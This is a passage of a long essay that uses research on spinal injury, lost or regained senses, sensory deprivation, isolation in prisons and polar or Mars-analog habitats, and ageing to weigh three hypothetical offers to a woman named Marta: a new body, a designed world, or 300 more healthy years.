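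Evidence from other methods also counts against James's strong claim. Reisenzein and Stephan (2014), in *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, report that most laboratory studies comparing people with spinal injuries to similar uninjured people found no significant difference in emotional experience. Drugs that slow the heart usually don't reduce emotion in healthy volunteers, and adrenaline injections usually don't create it. They also imagine a child whose fear rises and falls as a wasp hovers nearer and farther away, probably too quickly for sweating and blood pressure to keep up. They accept that bodily feedback can influence emotion, but think emotion can occur without it.

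Some researchers still interpret the spinal evidence as Hohmann did. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (2022) cites studies in which people with high, complete injuries reported less anxiety and weaker emotions than healthy people. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people with complete injuries had trouble judging their own emotional response to frightening or angry scenes but recognised emotion in faces normally. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a high injury dulls some emotions. Even Hohmann's most severely injured men still worried, got angry and cared about their partners.

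### Living without touch or position sense

When Ian Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carried touch and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving) from below his neck. He could still feel pain and temperature, and his muscles and the nerves that move them still worked. But he could not control his limbs, because he did not know where they were. He told Radiolab (2010) that he felt "disembodied" and once woke with a hand on his face without realising it was his own.

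Waterman learned to move again by watching his body and thinking about every movement. In *Movement without touch* (Oxford University Press, 2016), his doctor and collaborator Jonathan Cole describes Waterman's life four decades later. Waterman had married three times, ran a business that checks the accessibility of buildings and trains, bred rare turkeys, and had become a sharp critic of the scientists who studied him. His movements had still not become automatic, and he could lose control of them if the lights failed or he had a head cold.

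Waterman's life is good evidence that a person can keep their character, plans and relationships after losing most bodily feeling. It is weaker evidence of how likely that is, because he became well known partly for his remarkable recovery. Cole also gives no ratings of Waterman's wellbeing over the years.

A woman known as KS was born without any feeling in her body or head. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*, tested her at 40 and Waterman at 66. Each had to pick the true shape of their own hand from 15 photographs, 14 of which made it too narrow or too short. Waterman's average choices were within 9% of the true proportions and KS's were within 12%. KS had graduated from law school but needed a short lesson in finger names, which she seldom used. Her case suggests that a person can develop a mind and a conscious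 picture of her own body without ever feeling that body, though KS has been able to see hers all her life.

The two differed more in what they did automatically. People usually notice a target faster when it appears near their hands. When KS could see her hands, her reaction times depended on where the target appeared, but Waterman's did not. In a companion study, *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, KS at first had trouble tracing shapes in a mirror but improved dramatically after a little practice, while Waterman did not improve. Miall and colleagues think that KS, who grew up without bodily feeling, developed a visual substitute that works without conscious control. Marta would be in Waterman's position, so if her new body gave her poor feedback, she might spend years doing deliberately what someone born into it would do without thinking.

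### The brain's map of a missing hand

The brain may continue to represent a body part after it is lost. A strip of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains a map of the body in which the area for the hand lies next to the area for the face. After researchers cut off signals from monkeys' arms, the hand area began to respond to the face. Many neuroscientists concluded that neighbouring body parts take over the unused area. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* notes that this response is much weaker than the face area's own, and that it may come from connections that already existed.

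Most human studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show whether a person's cortical body map had changed. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one participant after a year and a half and another after five years. During the scans, participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After surgery, they tried to move the fingers of their phantom hand, which all three could still feel.

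The hand area responded to the phantom fingers much as it had to the real ones, and the lip area did not spread into it. A computer program trained on scans taken before surgery to tell finger movements apart could also identify phantom finger movements in the last scans. It was right 90%, 67% and 89% of the time for the three people, well above chance in each case. The person with the lowest score already had poor control of the hand before losing it. The maps also resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

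The sample was only three people, who took seven years to find, and each had lost one arm rather than a whole body. Still, scans of the same people before and after surgery are the most direct evidence available, and they suggest that an adult brain can keep its model of a limb for years without input from it. Other parts of the body's representation seem to depend more on recent input. *Neuroanatomical correlates of peripersonal space* reports that in 18 people with paralysed legs, the brain's representation of the space around the feet had shrunk, but it recovered after their legs were moved for them for 15 minutes.

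A lasting map in the brain could help Marta feel at home in a new body, but it could also keep her feeling the old one. According to *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions*, more than half of people with spinal injuries have chronic pain from nerve damage at or below the level of the injury. Many amputees have pain in the missing limb, so losing a body part does not guarantee an end to the pain in it. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015) found in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* that this phantom pain did not depend on how far the brain's map had changed.

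### A man who regained his sight

The best-known case of gaining a sense suggests that it is no safer than losing one. S.B., born in 1906, lost his effective sight at about ten months old, and surgeons restored it with corneal grafts some fifty years later. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) reports a study of him from his time in hospital until his death.

As a blind man, S.B. had been cheerful and proud of what he could do. He repaired boots for a living, gardened, and went on long cycle rides guided by a friend's hand on his shoulder. Six months after the operation he could recognise friends across a pub and cross roads with some confidence, but Gregory and Wallace found him depressed and felt that he had "lost more than he had gained". The world looked drab to him, and he noticed more and more blemishes in paint and wood. Some evenings he did not bother to turn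 on the light. He could read only a few simple words, and his workmates teased him for it.

They attribute his gloom as much to his standards as to his eyesight. While he was blind, he and everyone else judged his achievements against his handicap. Once he could see, he seemed to compare himself with men who had always seen, and his achievements looked paltry to him. In the adaptation model described earlier, his comparison level had risen more than his circumstances had improved. Georg Beer, who restored several patients' sight between 1783 and 1813, described a similar gloom in them and suspected that being so far behind other people their age hurt their pride. Marta could face the same problem if she joined people who had lived in computers or designed worlds all their lives.

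The case cannot show how much of the depression came from seeing. S.B. also had shingles and severe pain in his right arm, and his wife wrote to Gregory and Wallace that cruel treatment years before had contributed a great deal to his ill health. He died in August 1960, so nobody can know whether he would have adjusted with more time. Gregory and Wallace say a crisis was common in earlier cases, but doctors may have been more likely to write about patients who had one.

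In an interview for Web of Stories, Richard Gregory contrasted S.B. with a later patient who did much better, Mike May, a Californian who regained his sight at about 46. May was better educated than S.B. and had been a champion blind skier, and he did not become depressed. Gregory thought May might be the only known patient to have made a real success of recovering from blindness. The two men differed in too many ways to tell why May did better, but his case shows that gaining sight late in life does not always lead to misery. It also suggests considering what else a person has, including work, education and social standing, before predicting how a new ability will affect them.

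### Feeling at home in a virtual body

People can quickly come to feel that a different body is theirs. In 2010, Mel Slater and colleagues gave men headsets that showed a life-sized virtual female body. Some of the men saw from the virtual body's eyes, while others saw the body from outside. The researchers also varied whether the touches the men felt matched the touches they saw, and whether reflections in a virtual mirror moved with them.

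Slater's team used a questionnaire to measure whether the men felt that the virtual body was their own. They also recorded heart rate when something threatened that body, since people's hearts tend to slow briefly at such moments. Seeing from the body's viewpoint was enough to produce the illusion on both measures, even when the touches did not match. The heart-rate result is helpful because it is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, which the men might have adjusted to please the researchers.

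The illusion lasted for minutes, and the men knew they would soon take off the headset. They still felt hunger, balance, breath and warmth from their real bodies. The experiment therefore shows that the sense of owning a body is flexible, but it is weak evidence of how someone would fare if they had to work, age or be loved in a virtual body for years. First impressions may be a poor guide to how people feel later, since S.B. was excited by his sight before it disappointed him.

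### A mind with no body, or a simulated one

Every person in these studies had a living body that still sent signals to the brain. Even a complete spinal cord injury high in the neck leaves feeling in the face, hormones in the blood, and the vagus nerve, which runs from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. These patients show that emotion can survive a large loss of bodily signals, but nobody has observed a person who receives none.

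Theories of emotion disagree about whether Marta would still feel emotion. On James's theory, she would not unless something replaced the signals. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has proposed that the brain can also use an "as-if" loop to represent bodily changes that haven't happened. If so, she might keep her emotions without a body, as long as the transfer preserved the parts of her brain that model one. The lasting hand maps make this more plausible, although researchers found them by asking people to move their fingers, not by studying emotion. If emotion depends mainly on judging that something matters to oneself, she might need neither the signals nor a model of her body.

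A simulated body would be the cautious choice, because it could supply bodily signals in case they turn out to matter. Waterman's experience suggests that the senses of touch and body position would have to work well enough for Marta to stop thinking about them, and that a convincing picture of a body would not be enough.

*Sensing and feeling* describes a study that prompted people ten times a day to report what they were noticing and how they felt. They were attending to bodily sensations such as heartbeat, hunger or pain about 20% of the time, and more attention to the body went with worse mood and greater fatigue. This does not show that removing unpleasant sensations would make anyone happier, because people who feel ill or tired probably notice their bodies more.

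## Sensory deprivation, solitary confinement and sealed habitats

Marta's third offer would leave her body unchanged but replace everything around it. Nobody has lived in a world that engineers fitted to them, but many people have spent time cut off from the ordinary one. Their experiences seem to conflict. Students in the 1950s began to hallucinate after a day or two without normal sights and sounds, while anxious people today pay to float in dark, silent tanks and come out calmer.

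### The McGill experiments

In 1954, the psychologists Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University published the first experiment on the effects of unchanging surroundings. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a lighted cubicle, with breaks only to eat and use the toilet. The students wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that dulled their sense of touch (Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues, 2011, *A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation*). The hum of fans masked other sounds. The students therefore had plenty of light and noise, but both stayed almost constant.

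Many of the students had planned to use the quiet to think about their next term paper. They slept for the first few hours, then grew bored and restless, and sang or whistled. Many lasted only two or three days. Heron wrote in 1957 that isolation had impaired their performance on almost every test they were given, including simple arithmetic and anagrams.

The students also began to see things, from dots and patterns to whole landscapes. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that one saw a giant set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. The visions stopped as soon as the students left the cubicle, but headaches and trouble studying could last another day.

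The McGill group thought that the brain needs varied input to work properly. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, supported this idea with older medical cases. In 1863, for example, a doctor reported that at least seven patients became delirious two to four nights after he bandaged their eyes. But all seven were over sixty and in hospital for cataract surgery, and age or the operation might have caused the delirium. If the McGill group was right, a bright, comfortable designed world could still harm Marta by being too uniform.

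Later work made the hallucinations look less common. Lloyd and colleagues cite a 1969 review that counted only complex, meaningful visions and found them in 15–20% of participants. The McGill students could stop their visions by doing multiplication in their heads, so even a dull task gave some protection.

### The panic button

The psychiatrist Martin Orne suspected that some volunteers were reacting to signs of danger rather than to deprivation. Researchers had screened them for illness, had them sign legal releases and shown them an emergency button. Orne called such hints about how to behave "demand characteristics".

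Orne and Karl Scheibe tested this idea in 1964 by keeping the hints and removing the deprivation. *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and an optional adding task. Ten people went through medical screening, signed a release form and learned that they could press a red button to get out if they could not stand any more. The researchers also asked them to report anything strange they saw or smelled. A control group spent the same four hours in the room without the screening, form or button. The first group showed significantly more effects of deprivation on tests used in earlier research. Orne concluded that the usual trappings of an experiment could account for many of the reported symptoms, but not that deprivation is harmless.

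In 1991, Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill repeated the comparison in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* and found no significant difference. By then many people thought of isolation as relaxing, so the same cues may have seemed less threatening. But the study had only ten people in each group, and a study that small is more likely to miss even a large effect than to detect it.

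In 2009, the psychologists Mason and Brady reported that 15 minutes of darkness and silence could produce symptoms resembling psychosis. They used a questionnaire to choose nine people who were prone to hallucinations and ten who were not. *Sensory deprivation can produce hallucinations in only 15 minutes* (Edwards, 2009) reports that six of the nine saw objects that were not there, five saw faces, and two felt an evil presence in the room. The other ten had milder experiences of the same kind. The room had a panic button, though nobody pressed it. *An Alternative Interpretation of "The Psychotomimetic Effects of Short-Term Sensory Deprivation"* (Bell, 2010) argues that the button might have caused some of the symptoms by making people anxious.

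In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014) then repeated the experiment without the button. They put 36 people in the dark, silent chamber for 25 minutes and in an ordinary empty office for the same time, and listened through a microphone in case anyone wanted to leave. The average symptom scores are below, with higher numbers meaning more symptoms.

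| Group and measure | At home, weeks earlier | Empty office | Dark, silent chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to hallucinations, all symptoms | 37.0 | 36.8 | 49.3 |
| Prone to hallucinations, distorted perception | 3.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Not prone, all symptoms | 13.8 | 19.9 | 27.1 |
| Not prone, distorted perception | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

The chamber clearly had some effect even without a panic button. Anxiety probably doesn't explain the effect in the prone group either, because they were slightly less anxious in the chamber than at home. Expectation could still explain it, because everyone knew which room was the unusual one.

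For Marta, the scores for loss of pleasure may matter more than the visions. Among people not prone to hallucinations, they rose from 3.7 at home to 6.8 in the office and 8.7 in the chamber. More than half of the rise therefore came from sitting alone in an ordinary room with nothing to do.

### Floating by choice

A flotation tank removes more sensation than the McGill cubicle did. The person lies in the dark in shallow, skin-temperature water that contains enough Epsom salt to make floating effortless.

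For *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016) recruited 50 Swedes whose questionnaire answers indicated generalised anxiety disorder. Half, chosen by lot, received twelve 45-minute flotation sessions over seven weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 12, the average score fell from 10.0 to 7.1 among the floaters and from 9.9 to 9.2 on the waiting list. Nine of the 24 floaters who finished (37%) no longer met the cut-off for the disorder, compared with three of the 22 (14%) who waited. The floaters' depression scores also fell by more than half, though they had partly risen again six months later.

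People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so hope and attention could explain part of the difference between them and people who tried flotation. CADTH, a Canadian agency that assessed health technologies, found only limited evidence on flotation, from two randomised trials.

*Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018), an American study, found that anxiety fell in all 50 anxious participants after a single hour of floating. The average fall was 2.15 times the standard deviation of the changes, which is very large. But the study had no control group, so some of the relief may have come from an hour's rest or from finishing something participants had dreaded. Another 15 people never turned up for their appointments.

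The participants had much more control than the McGill students. They could turn a light on or off, talk to a researcher through an intercom and get out whenever they liked. About half kept the light on for most of the hour, and their anxiety fell as much as it did for those in the dark. Floating could therefore calm people without total darkness, although those who chose darkness reported larger gains in serenity.

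*A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (Garland, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether anxious and depressed people would accept repeated floatation sessions. The researchers assigned 75 people to six weekly floats, six floats on a schedule of their own, or six sessions in a reclining chair in a dim, quiet room. On average, people completed 85% of the weekly floats, 89% of the self-scheduled floats and 74% of the chair sessions. Hallucinations, such as coloured shapes, were rare and usually pleasant. The trial did not test whether floating treats anxiety.

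Two of its results are relevant to a longer stay. People who set their own schedule could float for up to two hours at a time, with at least 24 hours between sessions. On average, they chose to float for 75 minutes every 12 days, less than 0.5% of their time. Feelings of serenity and relaxation weakened over the six sessions in all three groups. These people seem to have enjoyed a short break from the world, but that doesn't mean they would want to live in isolation.

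### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend at least 22 hours a day alone in a cell. They did not choose it, cannot leave and often do not know when it will end. They can still see and hear, and many cell blocks are noisy, so they lose company and activity more than sensation.

Prisoners in solitary have worse mental health than other prisoners, but many of them were ill before they went in. Suppose a prison holds 200 people with a mental illness and 800 without one. Guards send half of the ill prisoners to solitary for breaking rules, but only a tenth of the others. If 10% of ill prisoners and 1% of the others harm themselves wherever they are held, the self-harm rate will be 6% in solitary and about 2% elsewhere, so solitary will seem to triple the risk even though it has no effect.

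A Danish study comes closest to avoiding this problem. Danish courts could isolate people awaiting trial to stop them from interfering with the investigation, so isolation was not mainly a punishment for disruptive behaviour. In *A longitudinal study of prisoners on remand* (2000), Henrik Steen Andersen and colleagues followed 133 isolated prisoners and 95 others. While in prison, 28% of the isolated group developed a new psychiatric disorder, compared with 15% of the others. Most of these were adjustment disorders, in which distress follows a stressful event, and psychosis was rare. The groups may still have differed in other ways, for instance if the isolated prisoners faced more serious charges.

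Records from New York City's jails show a stronger association with self-harm. Kaba, Lewis and colleagues examined almost 245,000 jail stays for *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (2014). Only 7.3% included any time in solitary, but those stays accounted for 53.3% of the acts of self-harm. After adjustment for serious mental illness, age, ethnicity and length of stay, prisoners punished with solitary were about 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves. The adjustment may not capture how ill each person was. Some prisoners may also have hurt themselves to get out of solitary, which would make self-harm a poor measure of psychiatric illness but would still suggest that they badly wanted to leave.

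*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) tested Colorado prisoners repeatedly over a year. The researchers expected long-term isolation to worsen prisoners' mental health, especially among those with a mental illness. Instead, average symptoms improved slightly at first in both the isolated and the comparison groups, then stayed about the same. Critics such as the psychologist Craig Haney object that many of the isolated men had already spent time in punishment cells before their first test. If most of the harm happens in the first days, the study would have missed it. Some men in the comparison groups also spent part of the year in isolation, which would have made the groups look more alike.

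The Danish study seems the best guide to the average effect, because its groups were less likely to differ in earlier illness and the researchers began following people early in their confinement. It suggests that a few weeks or months of forced isolation make some people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, but that most people do not develop a disorder. It provides little evidence about isolation that lasts for years.

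### Antarctic winters

People who winter at an Antarctic research station are also shut in, but they have colleagues and work to do. For eight months or more, darkness and cold make it difficult or impossible to leave.

The anthropologist Lawrence Palinkas studied American crews in Antarctica for decades. In one crew at McMurdo, the largest station, about three in five people said they had felt low during the winter, and a similar share said they had slept badly. Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 people at the end of the winter for *Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica* (2004), and only about 5% met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. The organisers had screened all of them before they went.

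Screening makes fair comparisons difficult because people who pass are healthier than average. An earlier study by Palinkas, *Health and performance of Antarctic winter-over personnel* (1986), avoided this problem by comparing 327 US Navy men who had spent a winter in Antarctica with 2,396 who had passed the same screening but gone elsewhere. The Antarctic group had significantly fewer hospital admissions in later years. The hard winter did not seem to have damaged their health, and some may have benefited from coping with it. But hospital records would not show milder unhappiness.

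*Psychological hibernation in Antarctica* (2018), by Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, followed 27 people over stays of about ten months at Concordia, a French-Italian station high on the ice sheet. In midwinter, even though conditions had grown worse, the crews used almost every coping strategy less, including solving problems, seeking distraction and comforting themselves. The researchers suggest that the crews had entered a kind of psychological hibernation, saving effort by engaging less with everything.

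Hibernation may be sensible for a winter, but it would be a poor way to live for 300 years. A resident in this state might report little distress, so a survey that measured only bad feelings could miss the problem.

### Simulated missions to Mars

Mars-500 was the longest simulated mission to Mars. Six men entered sealed modules in Moscow in June 2010 and came out 520 days later. They did experiments and maintenance, practised a landing and communicated with mission control under a delay like that of a real flight.

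Basner, Dinges and colleagues collected mood ratings, reports of conflict and alertness tests every week, and tracked the men's movements with wrist monitors. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (2014) reports large differences between the men that don't show in the averages. Two men had no behavioural problems and reported no distress in 17 months. Another reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, although they reached a mild to moderate level in only slightly more than 10%. One man developed lasting insomnia and often did badly on the alertness tests. Two others drifted away from a normal daily sleep cycle.

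The men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other. The two most stressed and exhausted of the six accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts. Perhaps it was easier to be angry with people outside than with someone they lived with. If so, residents of a designed world might also need someone outside it to complain to.

The wrist monitor readings are especially useful because rescaling cannot affect them. Basner and colleagues reported in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis* (2013) that as the mission went on, the men moved less while awake and spent more time sleeping and resting. That resembles the withdrawal at Concordia, but it might also mean that they had settled in, or that they had few reasons to move in a small set of rooms.

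NASA finished a similar mission, the second of its Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA), on 31 October 2026. Four volunteers spent 378 days in a windowless habitat of 1,700 square feet. According to NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2*, they went on simulated Mars walks, operated robots, repaired equipment, exercised and grew crops. Messages to and from the crew took 22 minutes to arrive, and for two weeks the crew lost all contact. Loggins (2026), in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, adds that they lived without outside sounds or live calls with family and friends.

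NASA has published the crew's recollections in articles and podcasts, but its mission page gives no measurements of their mood, sleep or conflicts. Although the recollections can show what the four noticed and missed, they are a poor substitute for weekly scores, because people who have just completed a hard year in public have reasons to remember it as worthwhile. A summary by the Mars-500 crew might easily have left out the man who reported symptoms of depression almost every week. Until NASA publishes its data, CHAPEA shows that four volunteers can complete such a mission, but not how well they fared.

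### What separates a bad confinement from a good one

Five features of these settings might explain why people fared so differently: whether they agreed to go in, what they could control inside, how long they stayed, who was with them and whether they had worthwhile things to do.

| Setting | Consent | Control | Duration | Company | Meaningful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill cubicle | Yes, for pay | Could quit, little else | Often 2–3 days | None | None |
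| Flotation | Yes | Light and exit | About an hour | None | None |
| Solitary confinement | No | Almost none | Days to years | Very little | Few |
| Antarctic winter | Yes, after screening | Some, but could not leave | 8 months or more | A dozen people to a few hundred | Yes |
| Mars-500 | Yes, after screening | Some, and could withdraw | 520 days | Five others | Yes, partly simulated |
| CHAPEA 2 | Yes, after screening | Some | 378 days | Three others | Yes, partly simulated |

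Consent alone does not protect people, because the McGill students had agreed to take part and could leave. A short stay is not enough either. Some of Mason and Brady's volunteers felt an evil presence within 15 minutes, while anxious people relaxed when they floated in a pool for an hour. The floaters were introduced to the experience more gently, could control the light, and were not selected for being prone to hallucinations. Any of these differences could have affected how people reacted.

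Company and useful work probably matter a lot. Crews with both lived in sealed habitats for over a year, and most of them remained free of serious illness. Prisoners with neither did worse, even though many were isolated for less time. But the prisoners also had not consented and had little control over anything, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributes. Separating the factors would require locking up randomly chosen people for a year, some with company and some without, which would be unethical.

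On this evidence, the safest designed world for Marta would combine variety, people she likes, work that matters to her and the freedom to leave. Mars-500 suggests that even then some residents would sleep badly or feel low for months, and that the designers might not know in advance which ones.

### Volunteers who know when they will leave

A permanent home would differ from all of these habitats in ways that no crew has tested. The organisers of polar and space missions reject applicants who seem likely to cope badly, so the illness rate of about 5% among people who passed this screening would probably be higher in a whole population. That population would include people with depression, people who came only because their partner did and, eventually, children who never chose to live there.

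Crews also know roughly when they will go home. Someone who misses a parent or quarrels with a colleague in month nine can plan to deal with it in month thirteen. Marta could not do that if she expected to stay for 300 years. Residents might instead do more to solve their problems, because waiting would not help. We cannot tell from the crews' behaviour whether they would, since the crews could all wait.

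A crew's work also gets much of its meaning from people outside. The CHAPEA volunteers could think of their repairs and crops as helping future astronauts, and scientists in Antarctica send their results to colleagues at home. If a new world had replaced the old one, Marta's work would have to matter to the people inside the new one.

A permanent home has some advantages over a crew's temporary habitat. Crews leave their partners, children and friends behind, live in cramped rooms that someone else furnished, and work with people they might not have chosen. Marta could bring her family, change her surroundings and make new friends over decades. A crew's year in a windowless habitat is partly a test of separation from home, which would affect a permanent resident differently.

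## Happiness in long lives as they are now lived

Marta's first offer would give her 300 more years in good health. Nobody has lived that long, but millions of people have reached their eighties and nineties, and researchers have asked many of them how they feel. Most people that old have some illness or frailty, which Marta's offer rules out, so the evidence mixes the effects of a long life with those of poor health.

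### How wellbeing changes with age

Buecker, Luhmann and colleagues (2023), in *The Development of Subjective Well-Being Across the Lifespan*, combined 443 samples totalling 460,902 people, all questioned more than once. They estimated the average yearly change in wellbeing in each of twelve age ranges, then added up the yearly changes. Between 70 and 80, for example, life satisfaction fell by 0.013 standard deviations a year, or 0.13 over the decade.

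| Measure | Ages | Change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 9 to 16 | −0.56 |
| Life satisfaction | 16 to 70 | +0.16 |
| Life satisfaction | 70 to 96 | −0.24 |
| Positive affect | 9 to 70 | −1.64 |
| Positive affect | 70 to 80 | +0.20 |
| Positive affect | 80 to 94 | −0.27 |
| Negative affect | 22 to 60 | −0.92 |
| Negative affect | 60 to 87 | +0.58 |

Marta is sixty, the age when bad feelings are lowest. Her life satisfaction is probably close to its adult peak, though her good feelings have been declining since childhood. If she ages as people do now, she can expect somewhat lower satisfaction and more bad feelings.

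The late fall in satisfaction is small and uncertain. On the British scale from 1 to 7, it would come to about 0.3 points over 26 years, less than the drop Lucas found after disability. Between ages 80 and 96, the estimated change is −0.007 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.028 to +0.015. Over those 16 years, that range is equivalent to anything from a fall of 0.45 points to a rise of 0.24.

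The estimates for affect are uncertain too. For positive affect, the interval includes zero in all twelve age ranges, but eleven of the twelve estimates are negative, and together they are stronger evidence of a long decline than any one of them alone. For negative affect after 80, Buecker and colleagues found signs that small studies with large increases were over-represented, so the late rise may be exaggerated.

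Oddly, satisfaction holds steady through adulthood even though good feelings fade a great deal. One explanation is that good and bad feelings both become less intense with age, which would fit the fall in bad feelings up to age 60. Another is that people come to judge their lives by what they expect at their age. A hedonist would worry more about the fading than someone who equates wellbeing with satisfaction would.

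More recent American data suggest a happier old age. In *Personality Profiles and Life Satisfaction in Aging*, Ryou and Kakuta (2025) analysed three rounds of answers from 2,424 people aged 65 and over, collected between 2012 and 2022. They sorted people into three personality groups, and satisfaction rose over time in every group. But people who died or became too ill to answer gave no later scores, so the rise may partly reflect who remained in the study.

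### Why comparing age groups can mislead

Many earlier studies found that happiness follows a U-shape, high in youth and old age and lowest in the forties or fifties. Most compared people of different ages at one time, which can produce a U even if nobody's happiness ever changes. Suppose that throughout adulthood, everyone born in 2001 rates their life 7, everyone born in 1976 rates it 6, and everyone born in 1946 rates it 8. A survey in 2026 would find scores of 7 at age 25, 6 at age 50 and 8 at age 80, a U caused entirely by differences between generations.

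Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Buecker and colleagues did this and found no U in any of the three measures. Satisfaction dipped by only 0.03 standard deviations between ages 40 and 50. They found no sign that the pattern of change differed between people born early and late in the twentieth century. They did not test whether some generations are happier than others throughout life, the difference that creates the false U in the example.

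The results also depend on the statistical method. Different researchers have used the same long-running German survey to find that happiness follows a U-shape with age, follows an S-shape, rises steadily or falls steadily. Some of them adjusted for circumstances that change with age, such as health, marriage or retirement. A curve adjusted for health estimates how happiness would change with age if people's health stayed the same. This is closer to Marta's offer, but the estimate depends on how well the survey measured health.

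### People who reach 100

Psychologists often describe the oldest people as unusually content. *Exploring Positive and Negative Affect as Key Indicators of Life Satisfaction* (2011) repeats the claim that people who survive to advanced old age are happier than any other age group. Daniela Jopp and Christoph Rott, however, reported in 2006 that the centenarians they interviewed in Heidelberg were about as happy as younger people.

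The centenarians in these studies were rarely in good health. For *Life Satisfaction in Centenarians* (Jopp, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024), researchers visited 148 Swiss people aged 100 to 106. The participants had six health problems on average, and more than half lived in care facilities. *The Relationship between Physical Health and Psychological Well-Being among Oldest-Old Adults* cites a Danish study in which 72% of centenarians had cardiovascular disease and 51% had dementia.

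The dementia figure reveals a serious gap in the evidence, because people with advanced dementia usually can't answer questions about their satisfaction. *Do Centenarians With Higher Life Satisfaction Live Longer?* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2020) could include only the 82 Portuguese centenarians with the mental capacity to respond. *Social Support and Social Resources Predicting Life Satisfaction Among Centenarians and Octogenarians* (Arieli, Martin and Poon, 2019) used 208 cognitively intact people from the US state of Georgia. If, for example, 49 of every 100 centenarians can answer and rate their lives 8 on average, and the other 51 would have averaged 5, the true average is about 6.5. Nobody knows whether 5 is right, and people with dementia may be more content than their relatives suppose.

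As with locked-in syndrome, the scores could also be high because unhappy people die sooner. Happier people tend to live longer, though good health probably explains part of the link. To learn whether reaching 100 made anyone happier, researchers would need the same people's answers from decades earlier. The centenarian studies show that a person can be happy at 100 despite several illnesses, but they don't reliably show how likely that is.

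### Would a longer future remove a benefit of old age?

The psychologist Laura Carstensen proposed that old age has an emotional advantage because people have little time left. According to her socioemotional selectivity theory, people who expect a long future invest in it by learning things and meeting new people. When the future seems short, they care more about how they feel now, so they spend more time with people they love and avoid pointless quarrels. Age matters in this theory mainly because older people usually have fewer years left.

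If people choose good company and present pleasures because their future is short, then giving Marta 300 more years could take that benefit away. At 80 she might still be going to dull dinners with useful contacts and putting off a visit to her sister.

Testing the theory requires changing how much time people expect to have without changing their age. Carstensen and her colleagues asked people to imagine having half an hour free and to choose between spending it with a close family member, the author of a book they had just read, and an acquaintance with whom they seemed to have much in common. Older people usually preferred the family member, while younger people were more evenly divided. When younger people imagined that they would soon move across the country alone, they too usually preferred the family member.

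In 1999, Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz tested the opposite change, the one Marta would undergo. They asked older people to imagine that their doctor had phoned about a medical advance that would give them 20 more years of healthy life than they expected. Their preference for the family member disappeared. Real events have shifted this preference too. In Hong Kong, younger people came to prefer familiar company shortly before the 1997 handover to China, which many saw as the end of an era, but a year later the preference had gone. When HIV was usually fatal, young men with symptoms also thought about possible companions much as old people did.

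These tests support the claim that how much time people expect to have left affects whom they want to see. They do not show that a short future makes people happier, because someone who chooses the author over a sister is not less happy for it. In 2016, Sarah Barber and colleagues came closer to measuring emotion when they had younger and older adults write about their future as either limited or expansive, then showed them emotional pictures. In both age groups, those who had written about a limited future remembered relatively more of the positive pictures, but a change in mood did not explain the effect.

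Grühn, Sharifian and Chu, however, reported in 2016 that people who saw their future as limited tended to have worse emotional wellbeing. *Longitudinal associations between time perspective and life satisfaction across adulthood* examined how concretely people pictured their future. People who scored one standard deviation higher on concreteness were about a quarter of a standard deviation more satisfied with their lives. When the same person's score rose by that much, their satisfaction rose by only 7% of a standard deviation. These are correlations, and illness could make people both less happy and less hopeful about the time they have left.

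Buecker and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with the theory, which predicts that feelings improve in old age, because they found that bad feelings increase. Carstensen could reply that bereavement and illness outweigh the emotional benefit of old age. If so, Marta could give up that benefit and still be better off by keeping her health. Her sister may not have received the same offer, so Marta would still be wise to visit her while she can.

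### Longer health and longer frailty

How much a longer life is worth depends on which part of it becomes longer. Without treatment, a woman might have 80 healthy years followed by five years of serious illness. A treatment that slowed ageing might let her live to 105, with 100 healthy years and the same five years of illness. A treatment that only prevented death might also let her live to 105, but with 80 healthy years and 25 years of illness.

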